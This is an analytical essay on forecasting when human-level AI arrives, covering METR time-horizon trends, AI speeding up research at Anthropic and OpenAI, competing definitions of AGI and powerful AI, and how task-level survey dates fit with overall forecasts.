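| One work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
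| Six work months (1,000 hours) | 4.6 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | November 2028 | November 2030 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | May 2029 | November 2031 |

Kokotajlo's change brings the date forward by about six months at the faster rate and 11 months at the slower one. A tenfold change in the target moves the date by only 3.3 doublings. This makes the forecast look less sensitive than it is, because the table assumes that some horizon on METR's tasks is enough for human-level AI. It has no row for a forecaster who thinks human-level AI also needs abilities METR doesn't measure, such as learning a job over several months.

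One argument for a fairly low target horizon is that most year-long projects consist of pieces that take days, so a system that can plan the project and do the pieces may not need a one-year horizon. An argument for a very high target is that a person's work on a long project depends on what they learned from the earlier parts, and a set of separate tasks hardly tests that kind of learning.

The forecast date also depends on how reliable the system must be. A company leaving a system alone with a year's work would probably want it to succeed more than half the time. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, requiring 80% reliability adds two doublings, or about seven months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower.

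The doubling time affects the forecast date more than any of this. For a target horizon of one year, a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays the date by 19 months. Misjudging the present horizon by a factor of 2.3 shifts it by only about four months at the faster rate.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. They had been doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The post attributes the extra speed mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reward it for correct answers. AI companies could increase this training very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but once it used a large share, they could increase it only as fast as they could add chips.

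As of November 2026, METR's figures don't show the slowdown. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an independent measure from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single score, also shows a fast pace. Among the models METR tested, a rise of about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the index's recent growth as 14 points a year, and OpenAI's growth on its own version as 16.4. If the five-point rule still holds, the horizon is doubling every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second. But both indexes are made of benchmarks, so they would share most of the faults of METR's tasks.

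### Progress that speeds itself up

The formula assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last one. But a system that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. Some forecasters conclude that the doublings must get shorter as AI approaches human level. If the next one takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one year after 16 months instead of 20 and becomes infinite after 36. With a 5% reduction each time, it becomes infinite after 72 months. Nobody can yet measure the reduction, and changing it from 10% to 5% moves the date of an infinite horizon from 2029 to 2032.

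The most plausible reason for doubling times to shorten is that AI does more of the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project builds this into its model by estimating how much AI speeds up coding inside AI companies. The model combines that estimate with the trend in horizons and the companies' revenue. Revenue is a partial check on the benchmarks, since customers presumably pay for work they can use, though it also reflects prices, marketing and how quickly businesses adopt new tools. The group's first forecast, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, included a chart in which AI systems would by now be completing software tasks that take people months. The group has since revised its dates.

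*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI doubles when total research effort doubles. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, which lowers *r*. Progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1, but fades if *r* is below 1, even after AI has taken over all the research.

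Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other obstacles, AI research would be going ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation. They don't claim this will happen. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data. Experiments need computing power, and if they need more of it as models grow, a software-only feedback loop probably can't produce accelerating progress. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more no matter how capable the researchers are.

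This explosive part of the argument applies only once AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. For the near future, it is more useful to ask how much AI speeds up research now. METR has tried to measure this at Anthropic, which let it work with internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw training data, computing budgets and the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

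METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR got a higher number because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of them better than anything available to the public, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

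METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but calls that share very uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Rodriguez reports that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it has lasted. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists their research and rarely carries it out alone. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

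Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it says the material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on them. It acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgment more than they should.

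The public evidence also has weaknesses. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. METR notes that the earlier period could have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out that Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors for much of that time. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding covers one input, the computing power used for training, so it and the economists' finding could both be right.

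Still, METR had access that no other outside group has described, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. *METR Time Horizons* had guessed that AI would speed up research about twofold once models had horizons of around six months. If METR is right, Anthropic reached that speedup with models whose public equivalents have horizons of about a week. A forecaster who accepts the finding should put more weight on the faster column of the table and less on a return to seven-month doublings. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads gives even earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, did this and got Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with something near full automation plausible by the end of that year.

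A twofold speed-up doesn't yet mean that the pace will keep increasing. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but says it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam's main objection concerns what the horizons measure. *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google, which have both published how often their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) complete employees' tasks of different lengths. From this data, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* chart was more than 100 times too high.

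He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

METR's researchers knew that their tasks were cleaner than real ones, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes their list of differences. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No task involves working or competing with other agents, few involve a limited resource, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. In an office, people also have to find out what the task is, and it may change halfway through.

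OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November 2026 report that Naam draws on, gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied a great deal with the type of work, and agents were much better at monitoring a training run than at launching one.

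METR's logistic curve can convert these percentages into time horizons. If tasks in the first band take about 2.8 hours and those in the second about 5.7, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubled roughly every five months, slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months but faster than its original estimate of seven. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. Two bands are limited evidence, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks in either band. But the pattern suggests that Naam's case for slow growth depends heavily on using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one.

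Agents seem to have improved most on longer tasks, but they keep failing at some short ones. Vague instructions, missing context and broken tools could explain these failures, since none of them depends much on task length. METR's designers removed most such problems from their tasks. If employers can't do the same, agents may become reliable enough for companies much later than the benchmarks suggest. If they can, by giving agents better tools and fuller access to company records, the 80% horizon could jump without any improvement in the models.

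There are several reasons not to read the 33-fold gap as the size of METR's error. METR's task lengths are based on how long skilled people new to the problem take, while OpenAI's are based on how long someone who does that work every day would take. Naam himself notes that this difference alone could account for a factor of up to ten. At the 50% level, a 40-hour horizon on METR's suite is about 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, so a tenfold correction would leave a factor of less than two. He also credits the *AI 2027* forecasters with warning that benchmark and real times could differ greatly.

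OpenAI's tasks also change from month to month because researchers decide what to delegate. OpenAI warns that these choices may explain part of the rise in success, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. The figures may overstate the improvement if researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, or understate it if they are delegating harder and vaguer work as they come to trust the agents.

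Agents don't have to succeed alone to speed up research. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were giving agents longer and more complex tasks, while people still set the priorities and assessed the results. By October the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. So Naam's figures are compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, where AI also helped mostly as an assistant.

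They are harder to reconcile with the dates in the table, which are for systems that finish the work unaided. If OpenAI's 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from its October level, it reaches one year on real tasks in September 2029, 16 months later than on METR's suite. At five months per doubling, it reaches one year in late 2030. The 80% horizon, with a doubling time of 19 months, would take about 20 years, but that estimate extrapolates from seven months of noisy data, and one quarter of good results at OpenAI would cut it by years.

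## What must an AI system be able to do if the forecast has come true?

A forecast of AI that can do every cognitive task is also a forecast of AI that can prove theorems, edit contracts and write essays. Forecasters rarely publish these narrower predictions, but to be consistent, they must give each one at least the probability they give the full forecast for the same date.

### The whole is no earlier than its slowest part

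Suppose that human-level AI means AI that can do every cognitive task. In every future where it exists by 2030, AI can also write a good essay by 2030, and there may be other futures where AI can write the essay but can't do everything else. So, for any given year,

P(whole) ≤ the lowest P(part)

By the year when the whole forecast has a 50% chance of having come true, each of its parts must have at least a 50% chance too. So the median date for the whole forecast can't be earlier than the latest median date for any part.

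A forecaster breaks this rule if she gives a 30% chance that AI reaches human level by 2030 but only a 20% chance that AI can write essays readers value by then. Any human-level AI could write such essays, so the second probability must be at least 30%.

She would also lose at least $10 by betting at her own odds, whatever happened. She should be willing to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if human-level AI exists by 2030, and to sell for $20 a ticket that pays $100 if AI can write valued essays by then. These trades cost her $10. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, she collects $100 on the first ticket and owes $100 on the second. If neither happens, both tickets are worthless. If AI can only write the essays, she owes $100 and loses $110 in total.

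She can't tell from logic alone which number is wrong. She could lower the 30%, raise the 20%, or admit that her idea of human-level AI never included being able to write good essays.

The rule applies only when both predictions are about what AI *can* do. A forecaster could reasonably give a 30% chance to human-level AI by 2030 but only a 5% chance to an AI essay winning a major prize by then, because someone would have to enter the essay and the judges would have to accept it. Both predictions must also use the same standard. If she defines human-level AI as matching the median adult, her forecast implies only that AI will be able to write essays as well as the median adult does.

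The chance that AI has every capability a forecast requires is often far lower than the chance that it has the least likely one. Suppose human-level AI consisted of ten capabilities, each with a 90% chance of existing by 2035. If they are independent, the chance of having all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, they arrive together and the chance is 90%. The chance could even be zero, if each capability were missing in a different 10% of possible futures, so that every future lacked one. If the capabilities are independent, the chance of having all ten reaches 50% only when each has about a 93% chance, which could be many years after the date by which each had a 50% chance.

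For AI, the answer is probably much nearer 90% than 35%. The same chips and general training improve many capabilities, and AI that helps with research could help build the missing ones. Genewein and colleagues add that any cognitive tasks still requiring people would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. But that pressure is strongest for capabilities whose absence delays other work, such as remembering instructions from one day to the next. A lack of good essays delays very little, so the ability to write them could come late even if all the other capabilities arrive together.

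### What follows and what doesn't

If an AI system can do everything, it can write well, whatever else is true of it. A forecaster can avoid this conclusion only by narrowing what "everything" covers, and so predicting less.

We can't infer that an AI system can do an easier task because it can do a harder one, though this inference usually works for people. Someone who wins a medal at the mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember a shopping list, because people who are good at one broad kind of thinking tend to be good at others. Different things are hard for AI. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) points out that the best models of 2025 did well enough on olympiad problems to earn gold medals, yet did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of spotting the rule behind a grid of shapes. When the models got the same grids as written descriptions,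 the top ones scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people, so the difficulty seems to have been in seeing the shapes, not in reasoning about them. In another case, an engineer enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse, though a person would hardly have noticed the difference.

Alexander similarly observes on Astral Codex Ten that AI can answer quantum physics questions, which take a higher IQ than most office work, but still can't do most office jobs because it gets confused, makes things up and doesn't understand its situation. He thinks this unevenness could last. An AI might beat experts in a contest by being hugely superhuman in some ways while still being idiotic in others, such as getting distracted and forgetting the problem.

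Models also differ in how they fail. ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, recorded GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing a set of small puzzle games and compared the models' reasoning with a written solution to each game. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes some kinds of failure that both models shared and others that only one showed. So a ranking of tasks by their difficulty for one model is an unreliable guide even to their difficulty for another model.

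A forecast that AI can do 90% of tasks allows any single task to be missing, but it rules out large gaps. If writing made up 15% of the list, the system could fail at no more than two-thirds of the writing. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance to AI that can do 90% of tasks must also give the tasks an average probability of at least 45%, since at least nine-tenths of them are possible in at least half of the futures. That forecaster could still give a single task, such as writing an essay, a probability of zero.

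### What "powerful AI" contains

A system could be weak in a few fields and still meet the comparison with Nobel Prize winners in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, but it must be capable of each specific achievement he names. His sentence about remote work is the most demanding if read literally, because it covers every job that a person can do from a computer.

The table shows what each item requires and what it leaves open on its own, though another item may fill the gap.

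| Named in the definition | What must also exist | What this item alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proves unsolved theorems | Long arguments that experts accept as correct | Choosing problems that mathematicians care about |
| Writes extremely good novels | Consistent plot and characters over hundreds of pages, in prose that strangers want to go on reading | Essays with something true and new to say |
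| Writes difficult codebases from scratch | Designing a large program, dividing up the work, testing and repairing the result | Finding out what the customer needs |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Keeping to a goal, remembering earlier steps, knowing when to ask for clarification | Getting better at a job over months |
| Uses every channel a remote worker has | Following a video, speaking on a call, ordering materials, directing an experiment | Doing the physical work itself |
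| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Copies that can work together on one project | Costing less than people |

"From scratch" is a demanding requirement. Among recent AI achievements, Genewein and colleagues mention converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This doesn't meet Amodei's description, because the new program could be checked against the old one.

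An AI's ability to write an extremely good novel doesn't guarantee that it can write a good essay, even though an essay is shorter and, for most people, easier to write. A novelist can invent the material, whereas an essayist has to find something in the world that is worth telling readers. Amodei's sentence about remote work gives a stronger reason to expect that the AI can write a good essay, since writing a column is remote work. If he didn't mean that sentence to cover every remote job, this is very likely but not certain.

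Amodei doesn't specify whether tasks that "take hours, days, or weeks to complete" are measured in the person's time or the AI's, which affects when AI would meet the requirement. At 10 to 100 times human speed, the AI would finish a person's 40-hour week in 24 minutes to four hours. If he means the AI's time, a week-long task would be 10 to 100 times longer by METR's measure, which counts human hours. That would take 3.3 to 6.6 more doublings in task length, or one to two more years at METR's latest rate. His comparison with "a smart employee" in the same sentence suggests that he means the person's time, which is the easier requirement.

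In the section on biology, he describes AI that can "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do", including inventing new methods. Biologists choose which experiments to run as well as solving problems that others have set, so his forecast includes judgment tasks as well as verifiable ones.

### Splitting cognition into abilities

Amodei lists achievements, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the underlying abilities that people use in all their achievements and tests an AI system on each. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over more than a century by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. Most major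 IQ tests now follow this theory.

The researchers drew ten abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of the total score, and set tests for the parts of each ability, many with a pass mark. A score of 100% counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
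| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
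| Visual processing | Tell which flat shape can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; pick the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for remembering new information. Models partly make up for this by keeping long documents and records in their context window, the text they can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, Amodei's powerful AI would need long-term memory too. The latest models METR tested succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person a week, so workarounds may be more effective than Hendrycks and colleagues expected. But a model may finish such a task in much less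 than a week, so METR's result doesn't show that it could keep track of a project for that long.

Whether a workaround counts depends on what the forecast is about. If it is about tasks, a system that uses notes to do the job still counts, just as an accountant may use a filing cabinet. Hendrycks and colleagues instead test the ability itself and turn off search tools for some of the tests. Two careful forecasters could therefore disagree about whether the same system is human-level AI.

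The bar for writing is low. Writing is worth three points, and a model earns all three by scoring at least 4 out of 6 on essay prompts from the GRE, the US graduate-school entrance exam. GPT-4 had already earned all three. A system could therefore score 100% without ever writing an essay that people would want to read to the end.

Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Replacement AI is close to what AI Impacts means by HLMI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that a high score predicts how much work AI will take over.

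The researchers gave every ability ten points. A psychologist might give reasoning more weight, because people's scores on reasoning tests predict their performance on many other tests. The researchers weighted the abilities equally because the same correlation may not hold for AI. They do cite studies finding that AI systems' capabilities rise together as the computing power used to train them increases, but a model can improve at nearly everything and still score zero on one ability.

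An average hides such a zero, and this is the main objection of Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ over all abilities)^(1/p)

Here *s* is the score on each ability, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores pull the result down more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages the results for *p* between −1 and 1, which lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24% (his 58% is one point above the published total).

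His new numbers depend heavily on how he treats scores of zero. A score of exactly zero would make many of these averages zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number. At *p* = 0 he gets 16% for GPT-5. Treating the missing memory as 1% instead gives about 39%, though a system that scores 1% on memory is not very different from one that scores 0%. He also notes that his 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but percentages on unrelated scales can match by chance.

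His objection is sound even if the replacement isn't. The lowest score is what matters when judging whether a forecast of AI that can do everything has come true, and for both models it was zero. Fourati finds the lowest score too crude for measuring progress, because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with him. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

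*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for its well-tested methods and precise human comparison. But it notes that they don't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. Amodei's powerful AI has to work by itself, so a score of 100% under their definition might not be enough for his forecast.

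In October 2025 Adam Khoja, one of the researchers behind the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% under it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these figures. He and Hiscott had gone through seven abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and judged that ordinary research and engineering would probably close every gap except long-term memory, which they thought needed a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024.

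If all seven gaps had to close and progress on each were independent, Khoja would need to give each about a 91% chance of closing by the end of 2028 to reach 50% overall. He presumably expects them to close together. Either way, a system that can't store new memories can score at most 90%, so his forecast implies at least a 50% chance that someone will have largely solved long-term memory by the end of 2028.

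## By what date should each capability appear?

Forecasters can predict directly when a capability will appear. Anyone can also work out a deadline for it from a forecast of human-level AI, since every capability the forecast requires must exist by the time it comes true. This deadline is only the latest date that fits the forecast, not the date when the forecaster expects the capability, which could arrive decades earlier.

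### Researchers' dates for single tasks

AI Impacts' surveys ask respondents directly when AI will be able to do specific tasks. The 2023 round covered 39 tasks, but each respondent saw only four, so about 250 people answered for each one. The median dates come from the same kind of averaged curve as the date for HLMI. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

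The table lists eleven tasks, including the six with the latest dates. "By" marks an upper limit, which is inferred for the essay and the laundry from their positions in the paper's chart. The last column shows how much the expected wait changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. These figures are averages that exclude the most extreme answers.

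| Task | Median date, 2023 round | Change in the wait since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | By 2028 | 1.2 years shorter |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a star's new one | By 2028 | 2.4 years shorter |
| Build a website that handles payments, from scratch | By 2028 | Not asked in 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | By 2030 | 0.7 years shorter |
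| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | About 2030 | 6.1 years shorter |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world by spending time in it | 2035 | 3.5 years longer |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 | Not asked in 2022 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not asked in 2022 |
| Carry out an original machine-learning study and write it up to conference standard | 2042 | Not asked in 2022 |
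| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | 0.1 years longer |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Not asked in 2022 |

About 14 months passed between the rounds, so a forecast date moved earlier only if the predicted wait shrank by more than that. The date for the history essay barely changed, and the date for publishable theorems moved about a year later. The forecast for best-selling fiction changed the most. AI Impacts says the predicted wait fell by more than half, so the 2022 round had put best-selling fiction at 2036 or later. The second-largest change, five years, was for giving good answers to questions with no settled answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor. Both tasks involve open-ended prose, and ChatGPT came out between the rounds, so respondents were probably reacting to its writing.

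Respondents expected AI to write good commercial fiction long before it did original mathematics. Grace and colleagues put the gap at 20 years, both for proving publishable theorems and for solving a long-unsolved problem. The survey's figures support 20 years for the unsolved problem but only about 15 for the theorems.

Of 18 tasks that the researchers compared with the 2016 round, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023, and three had earlier ones. But the HLMI date moved earlier over the same period, from 2061 to 2047.

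The wording of AI Impacts' survey questions could shift any of these dates by years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers about when AI could do a retail salesperson's job. Some respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, and their median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Others were given probabilities and asked for years, and about 85% of them named a year before 2043 for a 50% chance. Respondents who answered the same version also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the first group giving probabilities from 30% to 90% for 2043.

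### Do the parts fit the whole?

HLMI covers every task, so no task should have a later median date than HLMI, which was 2047 in the 2023 round. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so this should also hold for the averaged curves, apart from sampling error. Only one of the 39 tasks, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, has a later date, 2050. Two of the four whole occupations AI Impacts asked about, surgeon and AI researcher, also have later dates than HLMI.

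The mathematics forecast may not contradict the HLMI forecast. HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, and no human has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, so a machine could be a better mathematician than anyone alive and still not prove it. The three-year difference could also be chance, given how few people answered and how much they disagreed.

This explanation doesn't work for surgeons and AI researchers, because people already do those jobs. The more likely cause is how the survey groups its questions. The four occupations come just before the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), and all four have earlier dates than FAOL's 2116, as consistency requires. The task forecasts are almost as consistent with the HLMI forecast. So the survey contains two sets of forecasts that are each nearly consistent but contradict each other.

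Adamczewski pools the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Every task in the table then comes before full automation, but the last is 23 years earlier. It is hard to say what AI would still be missing in 2060 if it could already solve a famous open problem, wire a house and write a best-seller. He also takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, but has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

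The HLMI date has the opposite problem, because it comes so soon after the dates for the hardest tasks. Respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045 and to do everything in 2047. That makes sense if the last few capabilities arrive almost together, but respondents may have dated each task without thinking about the others. They also gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, which implies at least a 10% chance that AI can wire a house by then.

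In the 2024 round, the forecast date for HLMI moved to 2042. Unless the task dates moved too, AI is now forecast to prove publishable theorems three years after it can do every task. That would be a contradiction, because proving publishable theorems is a task mathematicians already do.

### Deadlines from overall forecasts

Anthropic's forecast has the nearest date. The company predicts on its website that powerful AI will arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. If that is right, AI that can write extremely good novels should exist now, in December 2026, or within a few months.

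Amodei has also made a broader forecast. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him saying at a talk in Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". For fiction, this is a much easier test to pass, because almost nobody can write a good novel. An AI system could be better at it than nearly everyone and still write bad novels.

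The table sets Anthropic's deadline beside those from other forecasts.

| Forecast | Date | Chance by then | What must exist by then | Does it require good novels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Anthropic's website) | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None stated, but "will" | Proofs of unsolved theorems, large programs from scratch, any remote job | Yes, extremely good ones |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project's target on METR's trend) | May 2028 | None, an extrapolation | All the coding done at an AI company | No |
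| First general AI system (Metaculus) | September 2032 | 50% | Two hours of conversation that passes for a person's, expert exams, interview-level programming, assembling a model car | No |
| HLMI (AI Impacts, 2024 round) | 2042 | 50% | Every task, including surgery and wiring | Yes, better than people's |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, later 2050s without that condition | 50% | Nine-tenths of the desk work in every mainly non-physical job, at the level of a 90th-percentile professional | Yes, if novelists count as an occupation |
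| HLMI and FAOL combined (Adamczewski) | 2073 | 50% | Every task and every occupation | Yes, better than people's |

The May 2028 date comes from extending METR's latest trend to the AI Futures Project's current target of one work year. The group has not published this date as a forecast.

Of these forecasts, only Anthropic's combines an early date with a long list of required capabilities. The other two early forecasts could come true without any improvement in AI-written fiction, and the other forecasts that require good novels allow 15 years or more. So a shortage of good AI novels in 2027 would count against Anthropic's date but tell us little about the other forecasts.

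The deadlines also differ from the dates when the same forecasters expect each capability. AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to write a best-seller about 17 years before HLMI. If it still hasn't by 2035, they will have been wrong about fiction, but their HLMI date could still be right. Anthropic's deadline for an extremely good novel is about three years earlier than the respondents' date for a best-selling one, which is arguably easier to write, since many best-sellers are not very good.

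The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its expert panel about a 2030 scenario of "rapid" progress, which includes AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality. This is a forecast of a vote, and the chance that the scenario comes true could be much higher or lower. The scenario could also be the closest match without the novels, because only some of its claims need to fit.

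### Which capabilities should come first?

AI should learn a task sooner if developers can check the results quickly and automatically. A company can reward a model whenever its code passes the tests, and can repeat this millions of times. Rewarding a good essay requires an informed reader, who takes several minutes and may disagree with the next reader. The company could use a second model as the judge, but then the first model learns to write whatever the second one scores highly, which may not be what people like.

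Essays are harder to verify than mathematics, but models became good at them first. In the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 was already much better at essays than at mathematics in 2023. General training on text is enough to produce competent prose, but most of the gains in mathematics came later, with training that rewards correct answers. So verifiable tasks should come first mainly where general training can't reach the required standard.

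A task can be easy to check and still get a late forecast. An inspector can quickly tell whether a house's wiring is safe, yet AI Impacts' respondents put wiring a house at 2040, presumably because a robot can't practise on a million houses. Their 2045 date for publishable theorems is harder to explain, since a computer can check a proof written in a formal language and a model can practise as often as its developers can afford. The date may be late because the task includes coming up with the theorems, which takes judgment about what mathematicians will find interesting. Respondents also answered a year before the first reasoning models, and few of them may have expected training on checkable answers to work so well.

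Models should be able to do short tasks before long ones because mistakes accumulate. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps, it will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, unless it can detect and correct its mistakes. Long tasks are also harder to train on. A model that spends a week on a project and is graded only at the end gets very little feedback to learn from.

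Some long tasks come early because they consist of many similar pieces that a computer can check along the way. Converting the 500,000-line program that Genewein and colleagues describe was one of these. Some short tasks may come late. A person can write a joke in a minute, but writing one may be as hard for AI as a much longer task, because the difficulty is knowing what people will find funny. METR's horizons can't show this because they are based almost entirely on software.

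Commercial value affects the order in which capabilities appear because companies choose what to train their models for. Better software earns an AI company far more than better short stories do, so the company pays for programming problems and expert feedback on code, and its models' fiction improves mostly as a by-product. AI Impacts deliberately excluded this effect from its survey by asking what a lab could build if it chose to. The survey's dates for neglected tasks should therefore be earlier than the dates when anyone sees those capabilities.

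Capabilities don't always appear in order of economic value, however. AI companies have put a lot of effort into olympiad mathematics, which few customers need, probably because it is easy to score and impressive to announce. Truck driving is worth a great deal, yet respondents didn't expect AI to be able to do it until around 2035.

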